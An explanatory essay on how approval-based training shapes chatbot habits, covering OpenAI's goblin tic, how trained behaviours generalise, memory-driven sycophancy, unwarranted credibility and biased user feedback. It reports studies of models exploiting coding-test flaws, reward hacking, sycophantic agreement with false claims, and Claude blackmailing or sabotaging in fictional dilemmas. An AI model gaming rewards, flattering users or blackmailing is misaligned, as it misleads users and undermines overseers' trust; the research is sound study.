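*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger habit, which OpenAI investigated with access to its own training records. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to count those too. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175 per cent more frequent and "gremlin" 52 per cent, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

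The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality, called "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, which means it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

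The instructions partly explain this, but training made it worse. OpenAI compared answers to the same training task with and without creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of goblins, but mentioning one is an easy way to sound playful.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions of goblins became more common with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Mentions remained much rarer without the instructions because they had started out rarer. If a word goes from 1 to 10 mentions per hundred answers in one setting and from 1 to 10 per ten thousand in another, it grows tenfold in both. The formula would give this pattern if the reward had acted equally on both settings,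 so training probably changed something they shared.

OpenAI also reused answers from this training as examples for models to imitate. Its examples for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins often, and further checks turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so mentions of frogs in an answer about ponds wouldn't count, however frequent.

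In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex, its coding agent, not to mention the creatures. The instruction left the habit in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the creature references.

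OpenAI's account is convincing about where the habit began, since the reward, the setting and the words all match. How the habit spread is less clear. OpenAI does not report training a model without the Nerdy reward, or one without the reused answers, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Removing some of a model's tics doesn't necessarily make it write more like people. *AI Tells* (2026), by the marketing firm Graphite, compared the overall word choice of newer models with that of human writing. Claude Opus 5.5 was closer to human writing than Opus 5, whereas OpenAI's models were moving further away, most recently with GPT-6 Astra.

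### Habits that spread and habits that stay narrow

Developers often have the opposite problem and can't get a desired habit to spread. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The best evidence on when each happens comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained separate copies of two small open models to mention goblins, reason briefly, be sycophantic or exploit flaws in coding tests. Each copy learned one behaviour under one of 15 system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), which made 120 trained models. The researchers then measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt than under the others.

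How widely the habit spread depended on how close the training prompt was to the model's default persona, the helpful assistant it acts as when given no role. Before any training, Zhao and colleagues ran 10,000 web texts through the models under each prompt and compared the models' average internal activity with their activity under the default. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the habit was confined to that prompt (correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other). The goblin habit appeared under nearly all prompts when the model learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly stayed within the training prompt when the model learned it under some of the more unusual ones.

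To test whether the correlation was causal, the researchers moved a "playful" prompt closer to the default before teaching the model the habits. They did this by training the model to respond to ordinary web text under that prompt as it would with no prompt. The gap between the training prompt and the others shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for sycophancy and from 18.5 to about zero for exploiting coding tests, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Training the playful prompt to resemble other roles moved it about half as far toward the default and shrank the gaps less, as the explanation predicts.

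This fits OpenAI's experience better than it first seems to. If we measure the difference in rates, as Zhao and colleagues do, ChatGPT's mentions of goblins also stayed mostly in the Nerdy setting. They spread only in that their rate grew by a similar proportion elsewhere. ChatGPT has so many users that people notice even a small increase, and reusing the answers could then carry the habit into the default persona.

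Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests why an instruction like the one in Codex may not fully work. They trained a model to accept every harmful request, using no system prompt. A prompt telling it to refuse such requests then reduced acceptance to 26.2 per cent, but before this training it had accepted none. Preventing the habit during training worked better. A penalty that kept the default persona close to its original state reduced exploitation of coding tests from between 42 and 55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt they tested, while the model still became more accurate at the task.

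When developers want a habit to spread, the content of the training matters as well as the setting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before this training, the model did one of these things in 22 per cent of tests. Training it on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted a very similar temptation reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the figure fell to about 3 per cent.

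Training on examples in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies of the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also led to better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

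The model also misbehaved more in one test when the story called the AI something other than Claude, so some of its good conduct may have been tied to the Claude character. Kutasov and colleagues trace much of the original problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, which did not prepare the model to act on its own with tools. Adding tool descriptions to the chat exercises helped, even though the tasks did not require the tools.

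What a model has already learned also affects how it generalises from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different sets of values, then gave both the same behavioural training. The models adopted different values. OpenAI noted in June 2026 that models which learn one narrow form of misbehaviour may go on to misbehave more broadly.

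A verbal tic, such as mentioning goblins, probably spreads more easily than good judgement because it fits into almost any answer, whereas a model has to recognise an ethical dilemma before it can respond well to one. Nobody has tested this directly. In small models, closeness to the default persona predicts a good deal about how far a habit will spread, but developers still can't reliably forecast this for a particular habit in a large model.

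### Habits in one user's memory

A saved memory can produce a stable habit towards one user without any change to the model's weights. Suppose a chatbot has noted that a user is a confident investor who believes in her friend's restaurant. In each later conversation, the note may make the chatbot more likely to congratulate her.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how such notes affect agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. An AI grader, which matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time, checked whether the model endorsed a claim it should have questioned or corrected. Across 14 models, placing the user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of these endorsements by 6.97 percentage points.

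Inappropriate agreement rose even when the models saw an earlier conversation with a different invented user. A long, impersonal analytical text slightly reduced it. The models may therefore be responding partly to the social tone of the material, as well as to information about the user. Each test covered a single reply to an invented person, so the tests don't show how the effect develops over months of real use.

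The way software stores past conversations can also affect how sycophantic a model is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems, which extract notes from old conversations, with giving the model the full conversations. The memory systems made the five models tested more sycophantic, and the extraction step was responsible for much of the increase. One plausible reason is that a short note keeps the user's opinion but drops their doubts. For example, the note "She wants to invest in the restaurant" could leave out the hour she spent worrying about it, which would make it easier for the model to agree with her.

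In *OP-Bench* (2026), answers written with memory also contained more affirmations, intensifiers and softening phrases, whatever the user's background or interests. But the prompt told the model to act as the user's friend and make its replies personal and engaging, which alone might produce such phrases.

The effect does not appear in every model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) generally links memory profiles to more agreement, but found no such increase in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was bad at building profiles. Information about the user did not make GPT-5.1 more sycophantic either.

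Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured the effect of changing a model's weights. They chose values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small Llama model using an AI judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down those values. After 1,000 training steps, the versions trained with the emphasis produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. That is less than the effect of a profile, although a result from one small model is hard to compare with an average over 14 models. Users can delete a profile, but they can't undo a change in the weights.

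## Why conventional behaviour makes a machine seem credible

A chatbot that congratulates a user on investing in her friend's restaurant may also quote figures on rents, failure rates and tax. She can judge the congratulations herself but probably not the figures, so how much she believes the figures depends partly on how the chatbot presents them.

Perceived credibility is how trustworthy and competent a system seems to its users, and reliability is how often it is right. Credibility is warranted when people believe a system more on the kinds of question it usually gets right and less on the others. It is unwarranted to the extent that something other than reliability raises it, such as a compliment or a confident tone.

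### The argument from cues

The argument that good manners mislead people about machines has three steps:

1. Among people, fluency, courtesy, confidence and responsiveness are rough evidence of competence and goodwill.
2. Training on approval rewards these cues directly.
3. The cues can therefore appear without the competence or goodwill that they used to indicate.

Suppose a colleague is right about 70 per cent of the questions you ask her. She sounds confident in 80 per cent of her right answers and 40 per cent of her wrong ones. When she sounds confident, the odds that she is right double from 7:3 to 14:3, which is a probability of 82 per cent. Suppose a chatbot is also right 70 per cent of the time, but training has made it sound confident in 95 per cent of its answers, right or wrong. Its tone carries no information, so the chance that a confident answer is right remains 70 per cent.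 Anyone who trusts the chatbot's tone as they would the colleague's will put that chance at 82 per cent, which is 12 points too high.

*Cognitively Inspired Components for Social Conversational Agents* (Clay, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) reviews research going back to 1994 in which people expected computers to follow social rules. When a conversational agent broke these rules, users could become uncomfortable or distrustful and hold back information. They also judged an agent's competence and authority by its social traits. But people do treat chatbots somewhat differently from humans. In one comparison, they sent a chatbot shorter messages and swore at it more.

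Fluency and patience can mislead us about people too, as when a charming salesman sells someone a bad car. But most people find it hard to talk fluently for long about a subject they know nothing about, and being patient with a stranger takes effort. Fluency and patience are informative partly because they are difficult for people in these ways, and a language model doesn't have the same difficulty.

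There is also good evidence that approval rewards these cues. For example, reward models gave lower scores to hedged answers, and Meta's users gave a thumbs-up to friendly goodbyes. It is harder to establish whether the cues mislead users, and the answer differs from cue to cue.

### Agreement

Researchers have studied agreement more closely than the other cues. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writers of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum 51 per cent of the time, although the forum's readers had judged those writers to be in the wrong.

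Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised "their" behaviour. One of the two (804 people) also varied whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like, and the other (801 people) varied whether participants believed an AI or a human had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges.

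In the three experiments, affirmation made participants feel 62, 43 and 25 per cent more in the right, and 28, 21 and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those given criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those given affirmation.

Participants nevertheless preferred the affirming replies. The October 2025 preprint, which covered two of the experiments, reported that participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in both. The published range, which includes the third experiment, is 9 to 15 per cent. Trust in the system's ability rose by 6 to 8 per cent and trust in its integrity by 6 to 9 per cent. Participants also said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the system again.

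These figures compare endorsement with condemnation. In the live chats, one version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified. Nobody had established who was right in those conflicts, so some of the distrust of the critical chatbot may have been deserved. The imagined disputes are better evidence of unwarranted credibility, because the forum's verdict provides at least a rough standard and participants put more trust in the reply that contradicted it.

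Participants did not seem to recognise the flattery, either. They called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. In the experiment that varied the supposed author of the advice, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

Participants in that experiment also gave the reply lower ratings for quality and trust when they believed that an AI had written it, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label and reported a similar result. A user can know that a chatbot flatters people and still become more convinced that she was right.

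In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison, between a sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their experiments, 391 people each discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher for emotional support, for recognising their strengths and for making them feel certain. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not detectably differ.

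In another experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

Users sometimes mistake agreement for expertise, but many may simply want someone to take their side. A click on the preferred answer doesn't record why the user preferred it. A developer who trained a model on these choices would reward agreement in both cases, and the model might then agree even with users who wanted facts.

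### Accuracy and approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how well users' ratings match a model's resistance to pressure. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, four personas. The baseline had no special instructions. The objective persona was to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, the soft-sycophantic one was to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the hard-sycophantic one was to agree even if that made its answers less accurate.

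| Persona | Correct after a user repeatedly argues for another answer | Correct on questions without pressure | Improvement in users' emails (scale of 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 53.0% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 54.3% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% | 0.24 |

The first two columns aren't comparable because they come from different sets of questions. The second column shows that the instructions hardly affected what the model could answer when nobody argued with it.

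Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the personas. On five-point scales, they rated the objective persona about 0.8 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. Another 198 people received feedback on two emails they had written. Those who got feedback from the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the baseline, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

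Participants rated the personas in discussions of policy questions that have no agreed answer, while the accuracy scores came from a separate test, so the results don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. But a developer who chose a persona by these ratings would have rejected the one that best withstood pressure. Naveed and Fain add that they did not separate disagreement from tone, so participants may have objected mainly to the objective persona's tone.

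However, neither sycophantic persona received significantly better ratings than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 per cent of the time on the three agreement tests.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) found that flattery can reduce trust. Participants saw workplace or personal conflicts, each followed by a scripted reply at one of five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic or "hyper-sycophantic". Screening left 1,003 usable questionnaires. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell as the replies became sycophantic. The fall was clearest for workplace conflicts and disputes about tasks. Perceived warmth also usually peaked at the affirmative level, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again with the hyper-sycophantic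 replies.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Cheng's experiments, which compared only two points on the scale. Their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, which may be closer to Yu and Rau's middle level than to the top. Yu and Rau's participants read a series of replies to imagined conflicts, which may have made excessive praise easier to spot, whereas Cheng's participants dealt with a single adviser. Together, the results suggest that training on approval favours moderate flattery that users don't notice. A good adviser often gives moderate support too, but training on these ratings would do little to make a model withhold it from a user who was in the wrong.

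### Style, confidence and length

Matching a user's way of speaking seems to have a narrower effect. Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues (2019), in *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent*, built a voice agent that adapted its word choice, utterance length, speed, pitch and loudness to the speaker's. Thirty people talked with it for 15 to 20 minutes, half of them with the matching switched on. People who spoke in a restrained style, with longer pauses, found the matching agent more trustworthy, while faster and more insistent speakers were indifferent. Only 14 participants had the restrained style, so this is weak evidence.

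Small talk had a similarly selective effect in earlier work that Hoegen and colleagues review, where extroverts found a virtual estate agent more trustworthy when it chatted with them. Both systems predate today's chatbots, which are far better at conversation. In the tangram experiments, GPT-5 usually passed for human once it described figures more as people do, but accuracy hardly improved.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. They were slightly more confident in their decisions when the system's certainty was high than when it was low, by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Whether the advice was correct changed their confidence by only about 0.14 points. Relying on a system's certainty is sensible if the system is right more often when it is certain,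 but rewarding it for sounding certain weakens that connection.

Longer answers can also persuade people, particularly when the extra length is an explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an explanation relied more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, participants got the question right only 17.2 per cent of the time, less often than when it gave a wrong answer without one. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because an explanation adds reasons as well as words.

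*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives a clearer example of unwarranted confidence. Twenty-eight people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read the model's explanations of its earlier answers, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

### Warmth

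Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate, so warmth may be worse than uninformative. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as how far a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. They rewrote the model's replies in real conversations to be more empathetic and informal while trying to preserve their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, on the rewritten replies.

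This raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points across four sets of questions, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when a message also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one of the paper's examples, a user who feels low suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

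On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on one test, so the training did not simply damage them. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest that the warm models had learned a human pattern. People often soften or withhold unpleasant truths to protect a relationship, so warm language and accommodation appear together in the text that models learn from.

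Other training might separate the two, and most of these models are at least two generations old. The experiment also did not measure whether users trusted the warm versions more. In Cheng's experiment on tone, friendliness alone had little effect on trust and did not change how participants judged the dispute. A warm model may therefore gain more credibility from agreeing with users, as warm models tend to do, than from its friendly wording.

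### How good manners help

Defenders of courteous machines can reply that an answer is useful only if people understand it and act on it. The explanations that made people accept more wrong answers also made them accept more right ones. Hoegen and colleagues cite research in which people who adapted to each other's conversational style found it easier to complete a task together. Clay and colleagues report that users withhold information from a machine that lacks social skills, so courtesy may also improve the answers themselves. For example, a resident who finds the care robot brusque may not mention that she has stopped taking her tablets.

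Courtesy may also make criticism easier to accept. In Cheng's experiment on tone, affirmation raised trust in the system's integrity by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the replies sounded machine-like. When they sounded friendly, the published coefficients imply almost no difference between affirmation and criticism. The estimate is imprecise and barely statistically significant, but it suggests a model could be friendly and critical without losing much trust.

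Whether a persuasive style helps overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose an explanation leads people to accept ten more answers out of every hundred, whether or not those answers are correct. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, they accept 9.5 more correct answers and 0.5 more wrong ones. If it is right half the time, they accept five more of each, and the wrong ones may do a lot of harm.

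The same reasoning limits how much accuracy a developer should give up for approval. After repeated challenges, the objective persona answered 81.9 per cent of the test questions correctly and the baseline 59.6 per cent. Even if users accepted every baseline answer, the baseline would serve them better only if they rejected more than 27 per cent of the objective persona's correct answers. Nothing in Naveed and Fain's results suggests that they would. Participants changed their opinions in 36 per cent of discussions with the objective persona and 38 per cent with the baseline, and they wrote equally good emails with both.

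The reply defends courtesy and clear explanation well, but not agreement. A doctor can be kind about a bad test result without changing it. Confidence helps users only if it varies with the reliability of the answer. A chatbot that sounds sure about the boiling point of water and doubtful about next year's rents helps its users judge which answers to rely on.

### When people stop checking

A record of good answers is better evidence than a pleasant manner, and relying on it is often reasonable. Suppose a user knows nothing about a system's reliability and treats every error rate as equally likely. After n correct answers in a row, the probability that the next one is wrong is

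1 / (n + 2)

Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and catches any error, and an undetected error wastes half an hour. Checking is then worthwhile while the probability of an error is above 2/30, or 6.7 per cent. After 14 correct answers, that probability has fallen to 6.3 per cent, so the user can reasonably stop checking.

This works only if the answers were correct rather than merely correct-looking. If 10 per cent of a system's answers contain errors and the user notices one error in five, she has a 67 per cent chance of noticing none in 20 answers. Once she stops checking, she may also count every unchecked answer as another success, although it gives her no evidence about whether the system is reliable.

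Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied such unnoticed errors with 36 people who did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent delivered correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants easily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one described the effect of repeated success: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

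Approving finished code can become automatic. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for this habit among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The approval rate rose from 30.5 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6 per cent in the second. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, it rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth to 42.8 per cent in the last.

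These figures can't show whether the reviewers became careless. The data cover January to July 2025, when the coding agents may have improved and people may have learned which tasks to give them. Yu and colleagues found no decline in how varied, specific or constructive the reviewers' comments were. The study did not measure how many defects the reviewers missed, which one would need to know to distinguish a bad habit from warranted trust.

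*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers switched an assistant from helpful to deceptive answers about videos. For short videos, the share of cases in which people asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video rose from 7.9 to 15.7 per cent. For long videos, which take more work to check, it rose only from 9.9 to 13.8 per cent. Some people evidently became suspicious, but most did not check.

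Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that early interactions with a system strongly shape how people use it later. A user who starts with easy questions, which the system answers well, may therefore also trust it on harder questions, where it has not been shown to be reliable.

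In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that people who used either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot felt increasingly understood, even though neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. However, their ratings of how helpful the conversations were did not rise. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one throughout, and its users were more inclined to act on its advice.

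People can also keep relying on a system they don't find credible. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A business owner kept using a chatbot that had promised her an investor presentation and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a figure in its investment advice said he had never trusted the chatbot. Both felt they could do more with AI than without it. The study recruited only daily users, so it excluded anyone who had given up after such an experience.

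Users who expect errors can protect themselves by checking the answers that matter. Users who have stopped checking lose that protection, and they can't tell the developer about mistakes they haven't noticed. They may even give a wrong answer a thumbs-up if it was polite and sounded right.

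## Whose feedback reaches the system and whose is missing

Developers don't hear about mistakes that nobody notices, and the feedback they do get has four other gaps. The people who use a chatbot are not a cross-section of the public. Most users never rate an answer, and the rest rate only some of their conversations. Companies also pay people to compare answers, and these raters may differ from the users in country, language or education. A company that closes one of these four gaps can still learn the wrong thing because of the others.

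### Who uses ChatGPT

OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, although according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), the count can include the same person more than once because people have several accounts and devices. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Relative to 2023, use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia.

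OpenAI also has a language model classify a million messages a month. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) examines the resulting files, which show how quickly the mix of users and requests can change.

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
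| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| Asking for practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Asking for help with programming, maths or data | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

These figures are shares of messages, so someone who sends fifty a day counts fifty times as much as someone who sends one. Users state their own age, and OpenAI guesses their gender from their names. The files have no breakdown by education. They also leave out business accounts, under-18s, and anyone who has deleted their account or refused to let OpenAI train on their chats. The sample therefore represents the people OpenAI can learn from better than it represents all its users.

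Researchers outside the company can't reanalyse these conversations, so many rely on public collections such as WildChat, the source of the user complaints that Jin and colleagues trained on. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) argue that such collections lean towards technical users, because people had to seek out an unusual interface or choose to share their chats. They instead paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations.

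Between 55 and 64 per cent of these conversations were personal, depending on the country. Users in Nigeria and Pakistan asked about religion, and Pakistanis often translated between Urdu and English. OpenAI's categories obscure some of this, since "practical guidance" covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. The donors were not typical of their countries. They did paid micro-tasks online, two thirds were men, and many were students.

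### Who presses the button

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks messages down by age, first name and country but does not report who rates the answers. Logs from smaller systems show that few people do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a chat tool for software developers whose users rated about 200 answers, or 0.6 per cent of the turns, spread over 2 per cent of the conversations. Cobot's users rated about one action in twenty, and a few dedicated trainers gave much of that feedback.

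The best evidence for Claude comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which classified over 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers warn that the data may overrepresent conversations that went wrong, because users chose whether to rate them. Anthropic also keeps rated conversations longer than unrated ones, so after a while it can study only the rated ones.

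The people who give feedback can change even if the users stay the same. Over the year, Sharma and colleagues found increasing signs of vulnerability in the rated conversations, such as isolation or a mental health crisis. Users may have become more willing to talk about such things. But the models had also improved, and people who used to complain about basic errors may have had less reason to rate anything. In that case, a larger share of the feedback would have come from people in distress. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, so a developer who assumes that a trend in the ratings is a trend among users could easily be wrong.

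### What silence does to an average

Satisfied and dissatisfied users may also differ in how readily they respond. Suppose a share q of users is satisfied, that satisfied users give feedback at rate s, and that dissatisfied users give it at rate d. Of N users, Nqs will then send a thumbs-up and N(1 − q)d a thumbs-down. N cancels out, so the observed positive share is

qs / (qs + (1 − q)d)

If 900 of a system's 1,000 users are satisfied and 1 per cent of them respond, the developer gets 9 thumbs-up. If 4 per cent of the 100 dissatisfied users respond, it also gets 4 thumbs-down. Satisfied users then account for 9 of the 13 responses, or 69 per cent, although they make up 90 per cent of all users.

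The same result is easier to handle as odds:

observed odds = true odds × s/d

Satisfied users outnumber dissatisfied users 9 to 1, but dissatisfied users are four times as likely to respond, so the ratio in the feedback is 9 to 4. The size of this distortion depends only on the ratio of the two response rates. If everybody responded ten times as often, the developer would have ten times as much feedback, and 69 per cent of it would still come from satisfied users.

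The developer also can't infer what share of users are satisfied from the thumbs ratings alone. When 69 per cent of ratings are positive, the share of satisfied users is 90 per cent if dissatisfied users are four times as likely to respond, 69 per cent if both groups are equally likely to respond, and 36 per cent if satisfied users are four times as likely to respond.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that dissatisfied users respond more often than satisfied ones. They cite one deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34 per cent of its answers were satisfactory, while their correction put the true figure at 83 per cent. By the formula, dissatisfied users would have to respond about nine and a half times as often to produce a gap that large. Because the example comes from a filing of their own and relies on their own correction,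 it is better evidence that such a gap is possible than that it is typical.

Other evidence suggests that satisfied users often stay silent. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), participants wrote down their reactions while they chatted, including where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. Depending on the topic, 69 to 76 per cent of the reactions were explicit affirmations. In WildChat, where nobody asked for reactions, praise was very rare. The two datasets involve different people and different ways of counting, but the contrast is hard to explain unless a lot of approval goes unspoken.

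Asking everyone for a rating introduces a different bias. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer asked people about a chatbot they had just used. Many rated it five out of five, but their interview answers implied a good number of ones and twos. Some of the affirmation in *ThoughtTrace* may be politeness too. The thumbs-up that Meta's friendly goodbyes attracted also push the average up. Developers therefore can't assume that missing feedback always makes a system look worse than it is, because the direction of the bias depends on when and how they ask.

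People's reasons for using a chatbot can also affect their feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares WildChat, whose users mostly wanted help with everyday tasks, with LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was collected from a site where people went to compare models. LMSYS-Chat-1M has shorter conversations, more edge cases and more ill-defined tasks. Someone testing a model with a riddle may reward a clever reply that would annoy them if they needed help writing a letter to their landlord.

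### A vocal tenth

Even if satisfaction has no effect on who responds, feedback can mislead when one group responds more often than others and has different tastes.

Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's users each have a 20 per cent chance of giving feedback, and 80 per cent of them prefer an agreeable style. The other nine tenths each have a 1 per cent chance of giving feedback, and 40 per cent of them prefer that style. With 10,000 users, the expected numbers are:

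| | Users | Prefer the agreeable style | Give feedback | Feedback favouring the agreeable style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal tenth | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 160 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 3,600 | 90 | 36 |
| All | 10,000 | 4,400 (44%) | 290 | 196 (68%) |

A style that most users don't want wins by about two to one. In each group, the people who give feedback have the same tastes as those who don't, so checking either group's feedback on its own would reveal nothing wrong.

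The size of the error depends on two things:

error = (the vocal group's share of feedback − its share of users) × (difference in preference between the groups)

The vocal group makes up 10 per cent of users but supplies 200 of the 290 responses, or 69 per cent, a difference of 59 percentage points. The groups' preferences differ by 40 points. Multiplying 0.59 by 0.40 gives 0.236, or about 24 points, which is the increase from 44 to 68 per cent.

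More users would not correct the result. With 290 responses, the standard error (the likely size of chance variation) is just under 3 percentage points. With a million users and 29,000 responses, it falls to about 0.3 points, but the result is still 68 per cent, so the developer would only become more certain of a majority that doesn't exist. Reweighting the groups to their true sizes would fix this example if the developer knew who belonged to which group.

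### The people paid to rate

Paid raters avoid the problem of people not giving feedback, because they judge whatever the company shows them. But they may not resemble the users, since companies often hire raters in the Global South, as Juzek and Ward noted.

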